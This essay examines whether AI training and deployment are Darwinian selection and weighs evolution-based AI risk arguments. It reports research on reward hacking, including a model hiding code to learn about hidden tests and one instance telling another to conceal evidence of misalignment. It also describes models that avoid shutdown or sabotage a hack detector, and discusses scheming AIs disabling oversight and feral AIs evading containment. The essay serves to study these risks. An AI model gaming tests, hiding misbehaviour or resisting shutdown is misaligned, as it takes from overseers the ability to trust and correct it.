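Successive releases of commercial models are harder to classify. A new model may start from an old one's parameters, or it may inherit only code, data and ideas. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers also borrow improvements from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says today's retrained AI systems show "persistence without descent". They accumulate improvements, but he calls the process non-Darwinian because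 the systems do not reproduce. He treats AI systems that replicate as a separate possibility.

### Paradigm and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* doesn't draw a single line between Darwinian processes and the rest. It defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, then distinguishes clear cases from marginal ones. The reviews by Dennett and colleagues describe five main respects in which populations differ:

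- how faithfully offspring inherit traits;
- how much variation there is;
- how strongly individuals compete to reproduce, so that one's success reduces another's;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning that small changes in an individual usually have small effects on its fitness;
- how far success depends on the individual's own features and not on luck or location.

A population that scores high on all of these is a paradigm case, in which selection can build complex adaptations. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) supports Godfrey-Smith's view that competition to reproduce is a core feature of such populations. A minimal case clearly meets the basic conditions but has little potential for further change. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of the cells in a worker ant, which divide, vary and pass on mutations but can't evolve very far. In a marginal case,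 it is doubtful whether the basic conditions hold.

Reproduction comes in degrees too. It is clearest when a new individual starts from a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell, when some parts specialise in reproduction, and when the whole is well integrated. Humans and oaks score high on these measures and buffalo herds score low. Viruses and chromosomes don't fit the pattern because they rely on other machinery to copy them, which Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction. Population-based training is similar, since a program outside the networks copies them.

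The table applies Lewontin's conditions to each candidate and gives it a place in the scheme.

| Candidate | What varies | What carries over | What gets copied | Do better variants leave more copies? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network from step to step | Nothing at any one time | Nearly all of each parameter's value | Nothing | No, each version has one successor | Not a population |
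| Circuits in a network | Strength, efficiency, speed of formation | The circuit's own parameters | Nothing | No, they grow | Marginal |
| Sampled answers | Wording and method | Tendencies in shared parameters | No answer directly | Rewarded kinds become more common | Marginal |
| Networks with different seeds | Initial parameters, order of examples | Nothing between runs | Nothing during the comparison | No, the worse ones are gone | Marginal |
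| Repeated hyperparameter search | Settings | Values close to the winner's | Settings, with changes | Yes | Minimal |
| Population-based training | Parameters and settings | Both | Whole networks | Yes | Minimal |
| Successive releases | Design, data, parameters | Code, data, sometimes parameters | Sometimes parameters | Partly, through developers' choices | Marginal |

Circuits resemble a marginal case that Boudry and Friederich mention, in which empires or societies grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. The circles that win through a head start are even more marginal, because their success depends little on their own features. Population-based training scores well on heredity and competition, since each new copy replaces another network. But its populations are small, and step 3 changes only a few settings. A genetic algorithm that mutates the parameters of thousands of networks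 would be closer to a paradigm case.

### Selection by persistence or growth

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle have argued that differences in persistence or growth can be enough for natural selection, even without reproduction. A grove of aspens, for example, can be a single plant with thousands of trunks growing from shared roots, and it can spread for a very long time without producing a separate offspring. It seems arbitrary to count this spread as selection only if the roots break apart. Grimmer also accepts "expansion, or persistence" as alternatives to differential reproduction.

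Dennett makes a similar case about the origin of life. Before anything could replicate, some chemical networks lasted longer or grew more than others, and this probably prepared the way for replication. He notes that Godfrey-Smith accepts persistence as a substitute for reproduction but considers it a weaker one, and complains that Godfrey-Smith doesn't say why.

Reproduction helps selection build complex mechanisms partly because copies provide more opportunities for improvement. If an individual has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a helpful mutation in each round, it takes about a thousand rounds on average to get one. A thousand copies will average one per round. SGD doesn't need the copies, because backpropagation calculates which changes will help. Training can therefore build complex mechanisms in a single network, even though an ordinary run contains no paradigm case of a Darwinian population.

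If differences in growth are enough for selection, then SGD involves Darwinian selection whenever one circuit inside the network grows at another's expense, with the circuits as the individuals. The whole network still wouldn't qualify, because it has no rivals to outlast or outgrow. Training networks from several random seeds and keeping the best would qualify as selection by persistence.

If "Darwinian" covered any difference in growth or persistence, even without reproduction, it would exclude very little. It would cover two savings accounts that start with equal sums and pay 5% and 2% a year, since the first account's share of the money rises from 50% to 70% in 30 years, as the replicator equation predicts. It would also cover pebbles on a beach, where granite outlasts chalk. Defenders of the wider definition can call these marginal cases, and Godfrey-Smith sees little point in asking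 how small a fragment of a Darwinian process still deserves the name. But calling training "Darwinian" in this sense would only mean that some parts of a network grow or last more than others. It would give no reason to expect traits to evolve because they help their bearers reproduce.

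## Risk arguments that need only training on a score

The best-known argument from evolution to AI risk doesn't require networks to reproduce, so it can apply even if training is not Darwinian selection. Yudkowsky and Soares make it in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for reproducing, yet people use contraception. If a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that care about something else, then training an AI to be helpful may produce one that cares about something other than helping.

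### The contraception argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection scored our ancestors on one thing, how well they passed on their genes.
2. It didn't make them want to pass on their genes. It gave them desires for things like food, sex and status, which tended to lead to surviving children at the time.
3. When people found ways to satisfy these desires without having children, they used them.
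4. Training also adjusts a network to improve a score on its behaviour, and any goal inside the network that produces the right behaviour will get a good score.
5. After training, a capable AI will have options that it never had during training.

An AI may therefore end up with a proxy goal, which was correlated with a high score in training but differs from what the trainers wanted. It may then pursue that goal in ways they would not have accepted.

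*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to the book, uses squirrels to explain the second premise. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, and may not know that they will provide food later. It would need a much more sophisticated brain to understand winter, hunger and mating and hoard nuts as part of a plan to reproduce, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before any such brain evolved. The urge works but is crude. In a handful of studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

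Human taste developed in the same way. A link between sugar and pleasure could evolve more easily than a built-in concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition when sweet food meant fruit, but now the tastiest foods are often unhealthy.

One objection to the third premise is that many people do want children. *A lot of people want kids* replies that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay donors, and most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents all disease by replacing a person's DNA with different molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually be happy for their children to have it, which would show that people care about children and not about genes.

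The imagined treatment is weak evidence, because Lewontin's conditions don't require DNA. If the treated children still resembled their parents and had children, they would count as an evolutionary success. Sperm banks are a better example, since they let men have real offspring with little effort, yet few men are interested. The human population has also grown enormously since the invention of farming, so human desires have not served reproduction badly so far. But the argument only requires that people's goals differ from the score and lead to different results when circumstances change, and contraception is a clear example of that.

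### The same result without offspring

None of the premises requires the network to have offspring. Reproduction comes in only because it is what natural selection happened to score. A toy network can learn a proxy for its score under plain gradient descent.

Suppose a network's tendency to give an answer is w₁h + w₂a, where h is how much the answer helps the user and a is how much it pleases them. In training, every good answer has h = 1 and a = 2, and the target for the network's tendency to give it is 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁ − 2w₂)²/2. The loss's slope in w₂ is always twice its slope in w₁, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows twice as fast. Training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, where the loss is zero. Pleasing the user then accounts for 0.8 of the tendency and helping for 0.2.

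The network's tendency to give an answer that flatters the user without helping (h = 0, a = 2) is 0.8. Its tendency to give a helpful answer that doesn't please the user (h = 1, a = 0) is only 0.2. The training examples were all correct, but no example had helping without pleasing or pleasing without helping.

Small random mutations, kept or rejected according to the loss, would take the network along the same path on average. The contraception argument therefore needs only selection in the broad sense, together with a change in circumstances. While helping and pleasing go together, the network behaves perfectly. (The argument that competition will make AI systems selfish is different, because it needs systems that leave copies.)

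The argument shows that training on a score can produce goals that differ from what the score rewards, but not how often this happens, how large the gap will be or whether the result will be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. This much stronger conclusion depends on further claims, including that some faults will stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its own goals or built other AIs, when it may be too late to correct them.

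Their evidence from current AI can also be read in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and that the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter, which can seriously harm a user at risk of psychosis. But if the people rating the answers rewarded flattery, then training produced what the score favored, and the fault was in the score. Researchers call this outer misalignment. In inner misalignment, the network pursues something other than the score, as in the case of contraception. The toy network is also an example of this, because its score was right for every training answer. Flattery in real models could be either kind, or a mixture.

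### Evolution shapes learners, and SGD shapes what they learn

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison because evolution works at two levels. Like CuriousApe11, he points out that natural selection shapes how a brain learns, including what it finds rewarding, and experience shapes the rest. Natural selection never changes an adult's brain to correct a goal that doesn't promote reproduction, whereas SGD directly changes the network that has the goals. Pope argues that the gap between human values and reproductive fitness is an easily predicted result of this two-level process, so it is no evidence about AI training.

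He also objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. People today learn from the modern world throughout their lives. A child who loves ice cream, for example, has eaten it and found it rewarding. On his account, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same system on different data. In the toy example, this would be like retraining w₁ and w₂ from zero on answers where helping and pleasing differ, instead of testing the old network on them.

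This argument works better for ice cream than for contraception. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up and acquired their desires in an environment without it. Pope could reply that sex was just as rewarding with the pill as without it, so these women were still pursuing what their own learning had reinforced. The mismatch would then be between natural selection and the brain's rewards, not between those rewards and what people want.

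For this reason, Pope's earlier post *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* proposes human learning and reward circuitry as a better guide to how an AI's values will form. This analogy fits SGD more closely, but it doesn't rule out proxy goals. A pupil whose parents praise good marks may come to love the subject, the marks or the praise. The toy network learned mostly to please, even though it had only one level of learning.

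Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent tunes every parameter directly, but suspect that this increases the risk. Natural selection had to work through a small genome, so it strongly favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors had to look friendly and honest to their companions before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and the simplest way to make an animal look like a good friend was to make it one. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that appears honest in each situation without caring about honesty.

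They concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, so the disagreement is partly about how strong this bias is. Mingard and colleagues found that randomly sampling small networks strongly favoured simple functions, but we can't infer from such tests whether being honest is simpler for a large language model than appearing honest.

### Whether capabilities will jump

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. The dispute bears on the fifth premise because, if an AI gains new options gradually, trainers may notice a proxy goal while the AI is still weak enough to correct.

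People who expect such a jump often cite humans, whose abilities grew very quickly after hundreds of millions of years of slow brain evolution. Pope attributes this to culture. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation, but humans began to pass on what they learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This assumes that an update in a brain carries as much information as a generation of selection, so the exact figure means little, but even if it is a hundred times too high, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast.

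In his view, AI development has no such reserve of wasted learning. To create one, a developer would have to use billions of times more computation on learners inside the system than on the process that shapes them, then delete each learner soon after. Researchers have tried mild versions of this two-level training. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation at the inner level as at the outer, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner-level computation.

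Pope still thinks progress could become fast in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own training data. He considers data collection riskier, because an AI that repeatedly chooses its own data could drift away from human values. He expects most alignment techniques to keep working as capabilities improve, and proposes testing this by pairing techniques with capability advances at random.

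Culture may also arise among AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI motivations will change during deployment as systems gain better memory, communicate with one another and keep learning. What a language model works out during a conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it, much as an animal's knowledge is lost at death. Letting models keep and share such knowledge would remove a bottleneck like the one Pope describes. But the resulting jump in ability should be smaller than the one humans made, because most of a model's abilities are already in its trained parameters and carry over to every conversation.

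### Training as breeding

Another reply is that training is more like breeding than natural selection, much as Boudry says of AI development as a whole. Breeders can check their results and change their methods when an animal turns out badly.

Zack M. Davis develops this reply in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Simplicia observes that breeding mostly works, since people have produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. If people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, she would expect the dogs to stay roughly loyal even once they were cleverer than their owners.

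She also questions the first premise. People say that a farmer who breeds only the cows that give the most milk is breeding for milk, not for reproduction, even though those cows have the most calves. By the same standard, natural selection bred people to mate, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease. People do want many of these things, so the result looks much more like what was selected for.

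Doomimir answers with cases in which breeding went wrong. Experimenters selected insects for small populations, hoping they would breed less, but the insects evolved to eat each other's larvae. Breeding from the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop produced aggressive hens. A hen can lay the most eggs in her coop by laying well or by bullying the others until they lay less, and the selection rule didn't distinguish between the two.

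Simplicia thinks these failures show only that breeders need to think carefully about what they are selecting for. An experiment from the 1990s supports her view. The geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens by their combined production, which gave bullies no advantage, and the hens became calmer and more productive. However, the first breeders could see the aggression, and selection can also change traits that nobody is watching. Deer can't easily distinguish orange from green, so tigers could evolve bright orange coats and still hide from them. Similarly, people who rate an AI's answers put little pressure on anything they can't see in those answers.

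Engineers can see very little of a network's goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they know less about how a model's parameters lead to its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA leads to an organism's behaviour.

### What extra control can achieve

Simplicia argues that trainers have far more control than breeders. Natural selection measures only which genes spread, while pretraining specifies billions of correct outputs. The gradient also shows which parameters to change. In the toy example, trainers could add the flattering but useless answer to the data, with a target of 0. The loss would then be zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so one well-chosen example would remove the proxy.

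Language models have another advantage over squirrels, which had to survive the winter before they could understand it. A model has read a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Suppose the toy network starts with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0 because pretraining already connected its answers to helping. Training on the original data would then move the weights to w₁ = 0.84 and w₂ = 0.08, and the network's tendency to give the useless flattering answer would be 0.16 instead of 0.8. But a language model has also read about flattery, cheating and deceit, and training could strengthen the connection between its answers and those as well.

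Doomimir is unimpressed by the good behaviour of current models because developers trained them to look good to people. Doomimir argues that humans in the ancestral environment would also have looked as if they were pursuing reproduction. Simplicia thinks aliens watching those humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have, but thinks they would also predict that a trained language model will care about things humans have no words for.

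Both characters accept that training can sometimes produce the intended result. Doomimir grants that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly for numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) would probably be right for larger numbers too. He insists that this depends on the task, the training data, the new situations and the method of search. Simplicia agrees, and thinks researchers can learn enough about these factors to choose good training methods. Doomimir doubts they will be precise enough. He argues that if a good future requires getting 100 yes-or-no choices right, random guessing would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries, and training that gets a few right would hardly help. Simplicia suspects that many imperfect sets of goals would still lead to a good future.

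Neither side can settle this by adding examples to the training data, because trainers can't safely include the situation that matters most, in which an AI could take control. A simulated opportunity tests this only if the AI believes it is real, and a real one might be a disaster. Dog breeders never faced this problem, since no dog could overthrow its owner. Trainers can still test how an AI handles smaller temptations, but Simplicia and Doomimir disagree about whether behaviour in such tests predicts behaviour in new situations, including one where the AI has real power.

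### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, proposes a more systematic way to think about which goals training will produce. In the model, cognitive patterns are patterns of thought inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. To judge whether training would favour a motivation, one asks what an AI with that motivation would do during training and whether that behaviour would strengthen the motivation.

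Like circuits, the patterns gain influence without leaving copies, so this is selection in the broad sense. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by a coauthor, describes three kinds of motivation that would do well under this selection.

| Motivation | What the AI wants | Why it scores well in training | What it may do once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness seeking | Influence in deployment, or something that leads to it, such as reward | High scores bring what it wants | Find new ways to get reward, perhaps by manipulating people |
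| Scheming | Almost any long-term goal | High scores get it deployed, where it can gain power | Disable oversight, steer the training of later models, seize control |
| Kludge | A mixture of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing users | The proxies went with high scores | Repeat familiar habits, probably without competent plans for new situations |

Suppose a programming task has a flawed test that accepts a fake solution. A reward-seeking AI would exploit the flaw for the reward. A scheming AI would exploit it because a lower score might lead training to change the AI before it could act on its real goal. A kludge would exploit it out of a habit of making tests pass. All three would submit the same program and get the same score, so we couldn't tell them apart by score.

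The follow-up compares this with human variation. Natural selection favoured the desire for status, the willingness to take risks and curiosity, at least in some people. These traits now lead to very different lives, as entrepreneurs, criminals or researchers.

Something other than the score must therefore determine which motivation an AI ends up with, and one possibility is the starting point. In the toy network, every combination with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has a loss of zero, so once the parameters reach that line, plain SGD stops changing them. Which point on the line they reach depends on where they started. For a language model, the starting point for reinforcement learning is whatever it learned in pretraining.

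Simplicity may also affect which motivation an AI ends up with. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia treats training as roughly equivalent to random sampling that is biased towards simple functions. If three motivations fit the data equally well, training would leave their relative odds unchanged. But it isn't obvious which is simplest. "Get a high score" is easy to state, but an AI needs a model of its training to act on it. A network can build each part of a kludge from habits it already has, though there may be many parts.

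Small differences in score could also determine which motivations training favors. A reward-seeking AI might work out how to exploit an unfamiliar test, while a kludge would only try its usual tricks. If this earned the reward-seeking AI an extra 0.01 of reward on average, then under the replicator equation it would make up a hundredfold disadvantage after about 460 units of time. This is only a rough guide, because motivations in a real network share parameters and are not separate types with fixed rewards.

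The model leaves out some influences on an AI's motivations, including reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause according to the follow-up. An AI with a kludge of conflicting habits could think carefully about them and settle on a goal that training never directly reinforced.

### Models that exploit flawed scores

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task, and recent models do it often on some tasks. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that cheating was more common on the first set because the model could see the whole scoring program there.

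A year later, cheating made a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

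METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
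| Successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Even without cheating, long horizons are hard to measure because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes 270 hours implausible.

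The test gives good evidence that the model exploits flawed scores, but not good evidence of why it does. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

OpenAI told METR of incidents that went beyond exploiting a test, including attempts by a model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. But METR warns that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. The behavioural selection model predicts the same problem, because if training penalises only the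 cheating that developers catch, an AI that has stopped cheating and one that hides it well get the same score.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

Researchers have also tested whether a model that learns to cheat starts to misbehave in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained language models on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited flawed scores in new tasks and, given a choice, preferred less knowledgeable graders. This suggests that they had learned something more general than the tricks in the examples. One of them, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and, in tests, tried to avoid being shut down, though the training data included nothing about either.

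These models learned by imitating written examples, which is not how reward hacking normally arises. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about some possible hacks, through extra documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on real programming tasks vulnerable to those hacks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

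Standard safety training on chat-like questions improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but not in tasks where it acted on its own. The behavioural selection model would predict this, because several motivations are consistent with good behaviour in chat. The experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary training, since the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the hacks in advance.

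They then repeated the training with instructions that said reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat almost every time it could, but other kinds of misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. They argue that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakened this association. The score rewarded the same hacks in both versions, so the difference in what the model learned must have come from the instructions.

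## Risk arguments that need reproduction and competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers what happens after training, when companies and their customers decide which systems to copy, imitate and keep running, whereas the experiments on reward hacking study what training does to a single network. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

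Selfish behaviour, in his sense, helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males spare these cubs would tend to become less common, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes. By this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, whatever its goals are.

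### Selection among systems in use

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because companies adapt them to different jobs. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models, reuse their data and designs, and imitate competitors. Some systems will also spread more than others, and Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how much a system spreads. He gives web browsers as an example from outside AI. Chrome's features attracted users, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

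Many traits that help an AI spread are good, such as accuracy and efficiency, but an AI can also spread by only appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A company is less likely to switch off an AI it depends on for daily operations than one it can easily do without. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it may earn its owner more. Even if most developers are careful, a less careful one could then take their customers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds a less obvious example of selfish behaviour, in which an AI helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand.

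A small advantage can be enough. Suppose 1% of the copies in use have some trait, and these copies multiply 1.1 times as fast as the rest in each generation. The ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. The two groups are equal when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives

n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

Half the copies have the trait after about 48 generations, and about 99% have it after another 48. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be short, perhaps eventually minutes long.

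In the first generation, the trait's share rises from 1% to about 1.1%, although no individual copy has changed. In the Price equation, all of this change is in the first term, the covariance between having the trait and leaving copies.

That term is missing inside a training run, because a single network has one successor at each step. The gradient can't replace it, because it measures each parameter's effect on the loss, not on the number of copies. Suppose one parameter makes a system harder to switch off after release but has no effect on its answers in training. The slope for this parameter is zero, so plain SGD leaves it unchanged. If customers then kept such systems longer after release and made more copies of them, the parameter would affect fitness.

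Hendrycks's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether gradient descent is Darwinian. It could apply to programs that engineers wrote line by line, as they did with browsers. It does require a market, or some other setting, in which the number of copies of a system depends on its traits.

His broad view of inheritance causes a difficulty. He maintains that retention, his name for the heredity condition, doesn't require reproduction because imitation is enough. But if competitors imitate a design, it can spread even if its owner deletes the original system. A model that lets its developers replace it with an improved version might have more successors than one that resists. Selection favours whatever spreads the inherited design, which need not include a desire by each system to keep running.

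### Human choice and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but call it domestication because people with foresight choose which systems to continue. They think even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines, because customers want obedient products and developers can predict some of the effects of a change before making it. An essay by Human Progress defines domestication by human control over reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam.

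Human choice can reverse the result of the 1% example. Suppose that each generation, people detect the trait in 20% of the copies that have it and delete those copies before they multiply. The trait then multiplies only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as fast as the rest, and its share falls from 1% to 0.1% in about 18 generations. If people detect it in only 5% of the copies, the factor is 1.045 and the trait still spreads. Its share stays constant at a detection rate of about 9%. Human control therefore protects people only against traits they dislike and detect often enough.

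Flattery shows how hard it is to apply this to real systems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, mentions the flattery of today's models as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated them. Hendrycks discusses it as a way for an AI to spread by only appearing useful. Both descriptions are reasonable. People did select for flattery, in the sense that they rewarded it, but many would not have chosen it if they had understood what they were rewarding.

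Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. Nobody would then be selecting for obedience, and systems that resisted being switched off would leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what blind selection would do, but disagree with him about whether a competitive market is an example of it.

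### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by Darwinian selection, and think such systems may appear soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry equates this with the distinction between domestication and going feral.

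Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is one of their examples of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites, although no one had selected for either. (It ran in a closed environment, so the code couldn't spread to other computers.)

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The agents also become better at modifying their own code. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tasks, and that scores on them largely decide which agents become parents. He is right that this makes it breeding. But the method already has variation, inheritance and many generations, so only human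 control of the scoring and copying separates it from an ecosystem.

### Whether breeding for intelligence is safe

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding intelligent machines is riskier than breeding animals. Breeders mostly selected traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't affect how well people could control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control other animals because they have more of it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, this selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control.

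Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades without making them harder to control. But chess computers are weak evidence, because no chess move can stop someone from turning off the computer. A coding agent works with files, networks and other programs, possibly including the ones that run it. Still, Boudry is right more broadly that being able to escape doesn't give a system a reason to do so.

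Researchers also disagree about who does the selecting. When a company releases a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and Müller and colleagues think the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the company selected for obedience, later users may select for engagement, evading filters or attacking other computers. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, though some have bad intentions, and that medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of independent breeders. He thinks that if many people select for different things, their choices are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

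Differences in what users want will stop a trait from spreading everywhere only if the pressures on that trait also differ between groups of users. Suppose one group wants fast models, another wants charming ones and a third wants models that are good at hacking, and none of them cares how easily a model copies itself. If easier copying increases a model's spread by 10% in every group, models that copy themselves easily will become common in all of them. Dog breeding is an example, since breeders wanted different sizes and coats but nearly all of them wanted an animal that tolerated people. The outcome depends on which pressures the groups share, and neither side has measured these for AI systems.

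### Control that selects for escape

Boudry finds the warning about imperfect containment most convincing. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, any measure that destroys most copies of an evolving AI will favour those that can evade it.

Suppose each copy of a feral AI makes 20 more in each round, after which defenders destroy 99% of the new copies and the old ones stop running. On average, each copy leaves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successors, so the population is dying out. A variant that loses only 90% of its new copies leaves 20 × 0.1 = 2 successors, so it doubles every round. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies therefore grows tenfold each round. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it will make up half the population after about six rounds, provided it starts with enough copies to survive the first few rounds. But if defenders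 destroy every copy in the first round, no variant can spread.

This is why Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. They also point out that a replicator doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous, as shown by the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. People and AI systems use some of the same resources, so an AI that copies itself efficiently could eventually take resources that people need to survive.

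Boudry thinks an arms race is more likely than a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and people could use obedient AI systems to hunt feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison works only while AI needs people to run its servers and power stations, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to lose this dependence eventually. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent ally, whereas feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI.

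### The July 2026 exchange

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but wrote that the original article overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Such tests examine a system's behaviour without revealing the mechanism behind it, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

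If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. If a million users each give the system one task a day, they will see about ten such failures a day.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that tests may show only behaviour, but notes that dog breeders relied on behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a breeder's mistake usually affected a few animals at first, whereas a company can release millions of identical copies of a model at once.

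They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. Boudry argues that deception in biology depends on a history of selection. A moth with misleading wing patterns survives more often, so the genes for those patterns spread. A language model gains no copies by misleading a user, so on his view it only appears to deceive. He cites the technology writer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

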